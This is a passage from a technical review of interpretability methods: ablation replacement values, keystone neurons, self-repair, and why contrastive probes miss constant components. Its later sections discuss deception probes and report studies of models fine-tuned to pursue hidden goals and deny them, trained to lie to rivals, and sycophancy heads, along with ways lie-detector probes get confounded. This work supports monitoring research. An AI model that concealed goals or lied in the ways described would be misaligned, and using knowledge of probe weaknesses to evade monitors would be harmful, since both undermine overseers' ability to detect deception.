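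Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 90 keystone neurons, or 0.0072% of the total. The table compares ablating them with several controls. MMLU tests general knowledge, MATH500 tests competition mathematics, MGSM tests school mathematics in several languages, and EvalPlus tests programming.

| Intervention | MMLU | MATH500 | MGSM | EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| Set the 90 keystone neurons to zero | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
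| Set 90 random neurons to zero | 70.6% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 54.5% |
| Set 90 neurons with large weights to zero | 67.6% | 29.5% | 64.5% | 44.3% |
| Set 14,272 random neurons to zero | 49.7% | 13.0% | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| Set 144,064 random neurons to zero | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Set the 90 keystone neurons to their average | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ji and colleagues chose the size of the keystone set by watching for the collapse, so the collapse is expected. The more striking result is that ablating 90 neurons is enough, when random ablation requires well over a thousand times as many. The set also hardly depends on the prompts. Five groups of entirely different prompts produced sets that overlapped by 97% on average in this model, and by at least 74% in every other model tested.

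Ji and colleagues write that the models lose all their capabilities, which is a stronger claim than the scores support. Guessing on MMLU would give about 25%, so a score of 0% means that the model no longer produces usable answers. The benchmark does not measure how much knowledge the model retains. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the damage was clearly general, since perplexity on web text rose from 11.78 to 522. Qwen3-8B also scored 0% on all four benchmarks, but its perplexity rose only from 15.74 to 19.53, so it could still predict existing text fairly well.

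Keystone neurons have high activations that vary little relative to their average. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B are similar, and Sun and colleagues could fix those at their averages without harming the model. But fixing keystone neurons at their averages, or at their values on the first generated token, did as much damage as setting them to zero. In two Qwen2.5 models, multiplying the neurons' outputs by a factor moderately above or below 1 also reduced performance sharply. Performance seems to depend on the small changes in these neurons from one token to the next.

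Another possible explanation for the effect of the averages is that they come from generated tokens, so they could be badly wrong at the first token of the prompt, where massive activations arise. Ji and colleagues say they replaced the values "during generation", which makes this explanation less likely, but it remains possible if the replacement also covered the prompt.

A contrast can miss a neuron whose output varies from token to token. Suppose a keystone neuron outputs 6 when the next token should start a new word and 4 when it should not, and that each case makes up half the tokens in both honest and deceptive text. The neuron's average output is 5 in both conditions, so the difference of means is 0. But fixing its output at 5 would remove its information about whether the next token should start a new word.

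Keystone neurons are therefore good candidates for infrastructure components, but Ji and colleagues did not report how these neurons rank under any contrast. They may rank low because they are strongly active on every kind of prompt, but they may rank high under a t-test, which divides the difference between the two conditions' averages by a measure of spread. A neuron that varies very little can have a large t-value even if those averages are close.

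### Difference and damage in the same component

To demonstrate the blind spot directly, an experiment must measure both how much a component differs between two conditions and how much damage ablating that component does. The table shows how far the experiments meet this requirement.

| Components | Difference between the conditions | Damage from ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Units with the lowest t-values | Present, with more activity on control prompts | Greater than for the selected units on one benchmark of six |
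| Concept heads | Small between formats, larger between relations | Not measured |
| Components that two tasks' circuits share | Present in every pair of prompts | Large on most tasks |
| Keystone neurons | Not measured | Total on four benchmarks |

The results weaken the assumption that a behaviour depends most on the components that a contrast ranks highest. They also support a premise of the argument for the blind spot, that language models rely heavily on components that serve many tasks. But none of the experiments identifies a component that a contrast missed because it was the same in both conditions, and that destroyed the behaviour under study when ablated. The massive activations remain the clearest example of a constant component that a model cannot do without.

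A first test would be easy because Jamaa and colleagues and Ji and colleagues both used the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Someone could run the 20 theory-of-mind stories through that model, record the activations of the 90 keystone neurons and calculate their t-values. Values near zero would show that a contrast can overlook neurons the model needs to answer any question at all.

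## How the replacement value decides what an ablation counts

To ablate a component, a researcher has to replace its output with some value, because a transformer has no value that means "this component is missing". Most of the common choices preserve part of the component's normal output. This is often the part that a contrast cancels, so an ablation can also miss components that behave the same in both conditions.

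### Five replacement values

In the table, a(x) is the component's activation on prompt x. The researcher chooses the reference prompts, which are usually examples of the task.

| Ablation | a(x) becomes | What happens to shared information |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | All of it disappears |
| Mean | The average of a over the reference prompts | Whatever the reference prompts share remains |
| Resample | a(x′), where x′ is a random reference prompt | Whatever the reference prompts share remains, along with details of x′ |
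| Counterfactual | a(x*), where x* is the partner of x in a matched pair | Whatever the pair shares remains |
| Optimal | The constant c that does the least average damage on the reference prompts | Any constant part that the model needs can remain |

Counterfactual ablation is the same operation as noising. Li and Janson (2024) introduced a newer method, optimal ablation, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They find the constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it with gradient descent.

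The two-component network multiplies A, which is +1 on prompt P and −1 on prompt Q, by B, which is 3 on both. The next table shows damage, measured as the squared change in output averaged over P and Q, which are also the reference prompts.

| Ablation | Replacement for A | Damage | Replacement for B | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Mean | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Resample | +1 or −1 at random | 18 | 3 | 0 |
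| Counterfactual | The opposite sign | 36 | 3 | 0 |
| Optimal | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

B's average, its value on the other prompt, and the best constant are all 3, so only zero ablation changes anything. The other four ablations, like patching, show no effect from B. A researcher who uses mean ablation to check a contrastive result, with means taken from the same prompts, will therefore miss the same components.

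Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) state in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation delete information that varies across the chosen prompts and preserve information that is constant across them. They regard this as an advantage because it isolates a task from things like general grammar. For the John and Mary task, they recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include whatever makes the model answer with a name, and mean ablation to those who take that behavior for granted.

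Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a short program, so they knew what each connection does. At every position in a text, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads uses the positions of the tokens, which it gets through a connection from the input. Setting that connection's value to zero removes the position information, but replacing it with the value from another text changes nothing the model uses, because positions are the same in every text.

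Earlier researchers had counted this connection as part of the true circuit and tested three automatic search methods, all of which used or approximated resampling. None recovered the full circuit. When Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit to include only the connections that matter under resampling, all three methods recovered it perfectly. They had missed this connection because it never varied, even though the program needs it. This directly demonstrates the blind spot, though in a compiled network rather than a trained one.

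The reference prompts can come from outside the contrast. Suppose B outputs 3 on both P and Q but averages 1 over ordinary text. Mean ablation with ordinary text as the reference then changes the outputs from 3 and −3 to 1 and −1, and this damage of 4 reveals B. A wider reference set doesn't help reveal massive activations, because they are nearly the same on almost any text. For the same reason, Owen and colleagues could fix them at their averages in LLaMA-3.2-3B without harm.

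### Deleting information and inserting misleading information

Zero ablation is the only one of the five that always removes the constant part, but many researchers distrust it because the component may never output zero. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage that an ablation can do. Deletion means that later layers lose information about the current prompt. What they call spoofing means that the replacement inserts false information, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or may contradict the other activations in a way that never occurred in training.

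A classifier might rely on a single component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component's information, a sensible model would give each label a probability of 50%. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong label. Measured by cross-entropy loss, the damage is about 0.69 in the first case and infinite in the second, although the model has lost the same information in both.

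Li and Janson want a measure of importance to reflect deletion alone, so they ask how well the model could do if the component carried no information about the prompt. They measure this by replacing the component's value with the best constant, because no other replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average. Resampling amounts to choosing a constant at random, and the average damage over many constants can't be lower than the damage from the best one. For component A, the damage is 18 with resampling and 9 with the best constant, so they would attribute the difference of 9 to spoofing.

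They compared the methods on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, ablating each of its 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks one at a time. Damage is the KL divergence between the original and ablated predictions, which is zero if the predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

| Ablation | Average damage | Optimal damage as a share of this damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
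|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation does about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation. Li and Janson attribute all of the extra damage to spoofing.

### A misleading value or a missing constant

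Zeroing component B causes 9 points of damage and optimal ablation causes none, so by Li and Janson's definition all 9 points are spoofing. But the network relies on B's constant output of 3, so one could just as well say that zero ablation removed that constant and optimal ablation put it back.

The two readings measure different kinds of importance. B gives the network no information about the prompt, so replacing it with a fixed 3 would not change the behaviour. B is still essential, because the behaviour fails when B stops working.

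Li and Janson's results suggest that both effects are real. For the median component, mean ablation does three times as much damage as optimal ablation. Losing the component's average can't explain this, because mean ablation preserves it. The average must often be a poor substitute, perhaps because later layers respond to it non-linearly. But average damage is 31% lower under mean ablation (0.0405) than under zero ablation (0.0584). Part of that drop may come from restoring constants that the model needs, and part from avoiding a value as unnatural as zero, and the experiment can't separate the two.

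A better choice of constant would not settle the matter for a component that barely varies. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values for a matched pair of prompts on one scale:

dose = 2 × (midpoint − replacement value) / contrast

The midpoint is the average of the component's activations on the two prompts, and the contrast is its activation on the partner prompt minus its activation on the current one. A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 replaces it with the partner's value. If B outputs 3.01 on P and 2.99 on Q, zeroing it on P is a dose of 2 × 3 / (−0.02) = −300. If B outputs 3 on both, the contrast is zero, so the dose for zeroing it is undefined.

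Ahmad and colleagues criticise zero, mean and resample ablation because the data determine the dose, rather than the experimenter. They regard only doses between −1 and +1 as normal for the model. But every dose in that range leaves B between 2.99 and 3.01, which hardly tests B's level. Any replacement that tests it must take the network outside its usual range.

Evidence other than ablation can help. Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with learned constants instead of massive activations, and it performed as well as the standard model, which suggests that massive activations act as constants.

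### Why 11.1% does not measure what contrasts miss

The other 88.9% of the damage mixes the effects of missing constants and misleading values in unknown proportions, so even for GPT-2 small we can't attribute all of it to constant components that a contrast would overlook.

Optimal ablation does not count anything that is constant across all prompts of the task toward a component's importance. A difference of means cancels these constants and also any signal that varies from prompt to prompt but has the same average in both conditions. Optimal ablation would count the loss of that signal as damage, so the 11.1% can include importance that a contrast misses.

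The figure describes the median component, but the missed share is a fraction of a behaviour's total importance, most of which may lie in a few components. Average damage gives those few more weight, and the average damage from optimal ablation is only 6% of that from zero ablation.

The experiment also left first-token activations in place, even under zero ablation. Li and Janson consider these activations part of the architecture because they are the same for every prompt. But massive activations, the best-known constant, typically arise at the first token, so even the zero-ablation figures omit the damage from removing a component's output there.

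GPT-2 may be unusual in how much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their syntax experiment in seven models with mean instead of zero ablation. In five of them, the drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more, because the average activations were close to zero and both methods therefore substituted nearly the same values. In GPT-2, whose averages often differ from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

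In the control, ablating random units lowered accuracy by an average of 1.68% with zero ablation and 5.82% with mean ablation, while the drop for the selected units stayed near 8%. The two methods hardly differ in five of the models, so most of the increase presumably comes from GPT-2 and Gemma. Mean ablation isn't always gentler, since it was apparently more disruptive than zero ablation in those two models.

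### Newer comparisons

*Thinking Sparks!* replaces the heads' outputs with zeros, partly because mean ablation barely distinguished between groups of heads in a pilot test on a small reasoning model. The paper treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads' complete output.

Several recent studies found that the choice of replacement value hardly matters. When *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* replaced the outputs of the top five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B with their averages, the GSM8K score fell by 36.3%, close to the 40.6% drop under zero ablation. These heads must therefore matter mainly for the part of their output that varies between prompts.

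In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. They used attribution patching to select the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, then replaced those neurons' activations with values from an alternative version of the problem. Accuracy on other tasks in the same domain fell by 25.9% on average, compared with 2.5% in other domains. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results.

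This agreement is reassuring about the neurons that Han and colleagues selected, but we can learn little from it about the rest. Attribution patching selects neurons that vary between the two versions of a problem, so every kind of ablation removes something from them. The results would differ most for constant neurons, which the selection had already excluded.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) shows that some gradient-based methods perform well when the final test patches low-ranked components, but much less well when it sets them to zero. The blind spot could explain this difference, since zeroing removes constants that patching leaves in place. But the difference could also arise because zero is usually further from the normal activation than a patched value, and gradient estimates become less accurate with distance.

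The choice of replacement value matters most when researchers keep a circuit and replace everything else. In one model, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that a circuit alone preserved the original prediction in 33% of cases when the other components were set to zero, 5% when they were set to their averages, and 3% when they were resampled. When the researchers ablated the circuit itself, the three methods gave results within seven points of each other.

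The circuit did best with zeros, even though zeros also remove the constants it needs, because many of the components outside it made the prediction weaker and zeroing them removed that effect. A circuit may therefore pass such a test because the ablation removed components that counteract it.

Optimal ablation has had mixed results. In Li and Janson's own tests, circuits of 1,000 connections reproduced the model's behaviour best when optimal constants replaced the other connections, with 32% less damage than under counterfactual ablation. But *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, found that counterfactual ablation led to better circuits than optimal ablation, and that optimal ablation did about as well as mean ablation. The benchmark used a version of optimal ablation that needs less compute because it learns the constants in advance instead of together with the circuit,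 so its results may understate how well the method works.

### Self-repair

Even zero ablation can miss a necessary component if others make up for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. They measured how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the predicted word, then ablated the layer by resampling. For most layers and prompts, the ablation lowered the score by less than the layer's direct contribution. They had expected it to lower the score by at least that much, since it could also disrupt later layers. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP blocks that normally lower the score of the predicted word lowered it less.

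McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be its only cause. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which encourages redundancy.

In GPT-2 small, three attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output in the John and Mary task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three reduces the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight backup heads increase their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

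A constant component can have a backup too. Suppose the two-component network has two copies of B, each outputting 3, and uses the larger output. A contrast gives both copies a score of zero. Zeroing just one copy also changes nothing, because the other still supplies the 3. Only zeroing both reduces the output to zero.

Ablating groups can therefore reveal what single ablations hide, but the number of possible groups grows quickly. GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLP blocks already form 12,090 pairs. Gong and colleagues avoid testing them all by starting from a set of components that the researcher already considers important. They compare each remaining component's effect before and after removing that set:

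growth = size of its ablation effect without the set − size of its ablation effect with the set

This score identified the eight backup heads at 0.941, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as a component that does nothing, so no score calculated from these can distinguish the two. Their own score was less reliable in 12 other tests on four groups of heads, where its rank correlation with measured repair averaged only 0.123. It also needs a starting set of components, and if that set comes from a contrast, it will omit both constant components and their backups.

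Ahmad and colleagues dispute that backups switch on when another component is removed. They argue that backups always oppose part of that component's signal and have less to oppose once it is gone. Suppose one component adds 4 to an answer's score and a later one subtracts a quarter of whatever the first adds, leaving 3. Removing the first component lowers the score by 3 instead of 4, which looks like repair even though the later component is following the same rule as before.

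Changing the main truth-tracking neurons in small steps can distinguish a component that switches on after damage from a counterweight. The first should stay flat and then rise, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion to the change. In four models answering true-or-false questions, 68 of 81 later directions responded significantly, and straight lines fitted the responses well. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested on the John and Mary task followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

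As *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress the predicted word almost stopped doing so. The two mechanisms may coexist, and the evidence covers only single-word answers.

If the later component is a counterweight, the drop of 3 correctly measures the first component's total effect. If it is a dormant backup, the drop can be small even though the model needs at least one of the two components.

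### Matching the test to the component

The best replacement depends on why a contrast would miss the component.

| Hidden component | Test that can reveal it | Test that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Near-constant output, such as a massive activation | Zero ablation | Mean, resample, counterfactual or optimal ablation |
| Response to context that both prompts share | Mean or resample ablation with reference prompts that lack this context | The same ablations with reference prompts that share it |
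| Scaling or gating | Multiplying its output by several factors and measuring confidence as well as accuracy | Mean ablation on the same prompts |
| Signal that varies within each condition but has the same average in both | Mean or zero ablation | Difference of means |
| Copying routine | Resampling from prompts where the copied word is different | Counterfactual ablation with the same copied word |
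| Component with a backup | Zeroing both together | Ablating one at a time |
| Component whose inactivity matters | Resampling from prompts where it is active | Zero ablation |

Running both zero and mean ablation on the same component takes little compute and can distinguish some of these cases. If zeroing the activation destroys the behaviour but setting it to its mean restores it, as with massive activations, the model depends on a roughly constant level. If both destroy the behaviour, as Ji and colleagues found for keystone neurons, the model probably also needs the activation to vary.

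A researcher who worries that zero is too unusual a value can also try values between zero and the component's normal level. For component B, a replacement value of 2 causes a damage of 1, a value of 1 causes 4, and zero causes 9. This steady rise suggests that the output depends on B's level throughout the range. If the damage appeared only near zero, the unusual value would be a more likely explanation.

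## What deception probes and steering vectors leave out

To monitor a model for deception, researchers usually start by training a probe to separate activations from honest and deceptive examples, rather than by ablating parts of the model. The table gives made-up strengths for four signals inside a model, averaged separately over prompts that call for honesty and prompts that call for deception.

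| Signal | Honest prompts | Deceptive prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the relevant fact | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A hidden goal that the model always has | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Intention to deceive | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Playing a dishonest character | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The contrast misses recall of the fact because a deliberate lie requires it as much as a true answer does. It misses the hidden goal because the model has that goal all the time. A researcher can find prompts on which recall is weak, such as questions the model can't answer, but no prompt turns off the goal. The intention to deceive and the playing of a dishonest character both remain after the subtraction, but they always change together, so the contrast can't separate them. More prompts of the same kind won't remove this confound.

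### Honest and dishonest instructions

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on pairs of instructions. One instruction tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a dishonest one. The same true statement follows both instructions as the model's reply, and the probe isn't given the end of the statement. The probe learns to predict which instruction the model received. Bajwa and Poesio later reused this design with their truncated statements.

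The model never lies in these examples, because the researchers wrote the replies and used the same ones in both conditions. Contrasting the conditions therefore cancels out whether a reply is false. The probe can only learn how the instruction changes the model's processing of a harmless sentence.

These probes still work well in some realistic tests. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random deceptive example a higher score than a random honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest examples higher than deceptive ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on scenarios such as a model concealing insider trading.

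In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes of this type on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the choice of tokens and the layer to see which mattered. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they tried only three layers of Gemma. Still, two "deception probes" can perform very differently just because their instructions differ.

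Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, and that different intentions need different probes. One of their test sets pressures a model to lie about facts it can state correctly. On that set, a probe trained on the standard pair reached an AUROC of 0.374, while one trained on a pair about giving convenient answers instead of accurate ones reached 0.697. They chose the better pair after seeing the results, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. But when they repeatedly picked the best probe on a random half of that test set, they picked the same one nine times out of ten.

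The probes may detect more than an intention to deceive. The standard probe flagged harmless fiction. It also flagged an honest admission by a model that had been told to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and was then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two fatal crashes. The probe may have been reacting to the model's departure from its assigned role, since an honest admission should not trigger a probe for the intention to deceive.

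*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) questions whether a model that plays a deceptive character on request is trying to deceive anyone. If it isn't, the instruction pairs contain no deception on either side.

### What a lie shares with a true answer

A model that lies on purpose about the capital of Australia must somehow represent that the capital is Canberra. It must also interpret the question, track who is asking and write a sentence. An honest answer requires all of this too. In the two-component network, B would supply the fact, and A would determine whether the model states it or reverses it. A contrast between honest and deceptive answers finds A but misses B, because B does the same thing in both.

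Some evidence suggests that the switch is small. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports an experiment that zeroed attention heads one at a time in three layers of Qwen2.5-7B, at the last token of the prompt. Zeroing clearly reduced lying for only a few of the 84 heads. Another experiment blocked information from reaching the fixed chat-template tokens just before the answer. Blocking information from the instruction to lie reduced lying, and so did blocking information about the subject of the question. The lie therefore depended on both, but contrasting an honest and a dishonest answer about the same subject would tend to reveal only the instruction's effect.

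Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found a similar division in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. Pandey ranked each model's attention heads by how much their output differs between wrong and correct user opinions, and separately by how much it differs between false and true statements. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same in both rankings, compared with about one expected by chance. Across twelve models, the median overlap was 67%. Heads that respond to an instruction to lie also overlapped with the sycophancy heads, by 25 to 74% in seven models.

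When Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, but accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The model apparently relies on these heads to avoid sycophancy but not to recognise false statements. Some other part of the model must support that judgement, even though a contrast between true and false statements helped select the heads. The ranking covered only attention heads, so the judgement may rest on MLP blocks, backup heads, or components that cancel. Pandey also reports that accuracy in Qwen3-8B stayed at 50%, but this is weaker evidence because guessing on a true-or-false task also gives 50%.

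In the two-component network, a steering vector built from such a contrast also misses B and changes only A. If B outputs 0 because the model doesn't know the fact, the product of their outputs stays at 0, and steering towards honesty can't produce a true answer.

Removing features that a truth probe is sensitive to may not make a model honest, even when the model knows the fact. Tiwari and colleagues instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to deceive, then ablated features that affected both the truth probe and the model's answer. Of 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Accuracy did not rise above its original 40%. The ablation mostly pushed the model towards "False", whether or not that was correct.

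The best direction for detecting a behaviour may not be the best one for steering it. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, gave the better detector and the difference of means gave the better steering vector. They found the reverse for sycophancy.

### A goal that is always active

Suppose a company trains a model to favour one supplier of computer chips, and this preference adds the value 2 to the residual stream on every prompt. The value is the same whether the model is honest or lying, so it cancels in every contrast between prompts to this model.

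The preference still affects behaviour when it is relevant to the conversation. Let s be 1 when the user asks what to buy and 0 otherwise. The push towards the supplier is then 2 × s, which is 2 on shopping questions and 0 on all others. Comparing the two kinds of question can reveal s and may also reveal the push, for example as a direction that favours the supplier's name. But any model processes shopping questions differently from other questions, and the comparison does not separate that ordinary difference from the effect of the preference. To isolate the preference, a researcher needs a case in which it has a different value, such as an earlier version of the model.

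Smith and colleagues borrow the term passive deception from research on animals. A stick insect's body misleads predators, and the insect can't turn this off. They distinguish this from conditioned deception, as in a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice. Comparing the model's answers to Alice and Bob would expose the rule, but a stick insect is never undisguised, so there is nothing to compare. Smith and colleagues leave passive deception aside because they want to detect models that deliberately influence people's beliefs. However, a model could lie deliberately in pursuit of a constant goal, so the deception they want to detect can also involve a component that stays the same in both conditions.

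One way around the problem is to ask the model about its goal. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) studied eight versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The study compared each version's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it did not have. Each version had the same hidden goal in both conditions, but only the denials of that goal were lies. The probe separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 for five versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last.

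This method detects a lie about the goal, so it works only if someone first guesses what the goal might be and the model represents its denial as false. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one version to steer enterprise customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out chips, and to behave normally with free users. With enterprise customers, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 2% of the honest ones. With free users, at a threshold that again flagged 2% of honest denials, it flagged only 2% of the denials of the Bird Labs goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may "believe" it has no such goal.

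The Bird Labs goal is therefore active with one kind of customer and apparently inactive with the other, so contrasting the two could in principle find it. But if a researcher tested the model only as a free user, the goal would be inactive on both sides of every comparison.

This test may not need the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked the model directly whether it had lied and scored how likely it was to admit it versus deny it. This score had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight versions, against 0.908 for the probe. Neither method searches for a signal that is the same on every prompt. The claim that contrasts miss a constant goal is therefore supported by the arithmetic and by near-constant components such as massive activations, not by a goal found in a trained model.

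### Labels that always agree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used a game to isolate confounding. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, and the code that links letters to bits changes on every trial, so the probe can't succeed just by tracking one letter.

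| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

With an ally, the bit and the prescribed answer are always equal. A probe trained on ally trials to predict the bit receives exactly the same labels as one trained to predict the prescribed answer, so training produces the same probe. To see what can go wrong, write the bit as t and the prescribed answer as a, with −1 in place of 0, and suppose the probe learns these weights:

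score = 0.2 × t + 0.8 × a

The probe is always right on ally trials, where a = t and the score is t, but always wrong on rival trials, where a = −t and the score is −0.6 × t. Weights of 0.8 on t and 0.2 on a would fit the ally trials equally well and also give the right answer on rival trials, so the ally trials alone can't show which weights are better.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial. At the final layer, probes fitted only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, while probes fitted on both ally and rival trials reached 1.000 on the same activations. The truth was therefore still recoverable from the activations, although the low score alone could suggest that the model had hidden or erased it.

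Cancellation can't explain the AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. The secret bit takes both values on ally trials, so it varies within the training data. If the bit had cancelled, the probe would have learned nothing about it and scored about 0.5. Instead, the probe ranked almost every pair of rival trials in the wrong order, which it could do only by using a signal closely tied to the bit.

Fixing confounding requires examples in which the two labels disagree, which the rival trials supply, while fixing cancellation requires examples in which the missing signal takes a different value. Cancellation also occurs in the ally trials. The user's role is the same in all of them, so the probe can't learn that the role reverses the answer.

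The mixed probes had other advantages besides the separated labels. They trained on about twice as many examples, including labelled rival trials that might not be available before anyone has caught the model lying. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may detect a copy of the input. In a harder version, a similar Gemma model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000. This makes simple copying less likely, although that model lied on only some rival trials.

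Confounded training data do not always produce a reversed probe. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes fitted on ally trials still scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. A good validation score does not rule out a reversed probe. Jayabahu compared two probes on the same prompt for Llama-3.1-8B. Both were perfect on new ally trials, but on rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

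In another Gemma model, which was told to lie to rivals, the more accurate truth probe, the mixed one, also had less influence as a steering vector. On rival trials where the bit was 1, steering with the mixed probe's direction moved the share of truthful answers only between 37% and 52%, while the ally-only probe's direction moved it between 16% and 93%.

Instruction pairs can have the same problem when the model writes its own replies. With equal numbers of honest and deceptive instructions, the label "told to deceive" matches the label "the model lied" at this rate:

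agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction]

On rival trials of the game, Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so labels based on the instruction matched labels based on the model's behaviour in about 78.5% of examples. Gemma-2-9B always followed both instructions, so its labels matched in 100%. When a probe is fitted to such data, we can't tell whether it has learned to recognise the instruction or the lie.

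von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for confounding in eight published probes. They gave models personas that deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected their false answers along with true answers from the default assistant. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the default assistant consistently says, even if it matched the persona's beliefs.

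In the table's first test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed by detecting the persona prompt. In the second, both answers follow the persona prompt. In the third, the correct answer disobeys an instruction and the wrong answer obeys it. For instance, if the instruction requires square brackets, the two answers to 7 + 6 could be "(13)" and "[11]". The scores are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

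| Training data of the probe | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
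| Statements and questions with forced wrong answers (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Using the same persona prompt for both answers deliberately cancels the prompt out of the comparison. The prompt can then no longer serve as a shortcut, and the instruction-pair probe scores below chance. Cancellation can therefore remove confounding, but it also prevents the comparison from revealing anything about the cancelled variable.

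The obedience scores suggest that many probes classify disobedient answers as dishonest. This also fits the Boeing example, in which the truthful answer went against the role. von Klinski and colleagues deliberately trained their new probe partly on questions where the instructions demanded a wrong answer, so that a truthful answer was disobedient. Its perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the persona test is better evidence, but they expect more confounders to be found. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

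### Safety and general ability

Searches for safety-related components also run into shared machinery. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether safety occupies a separate set of directions in five Llama and Qwen models. Three of the tests compared how safety training had changed the models' weights with how later training on mathematics or harmful examples changed them.

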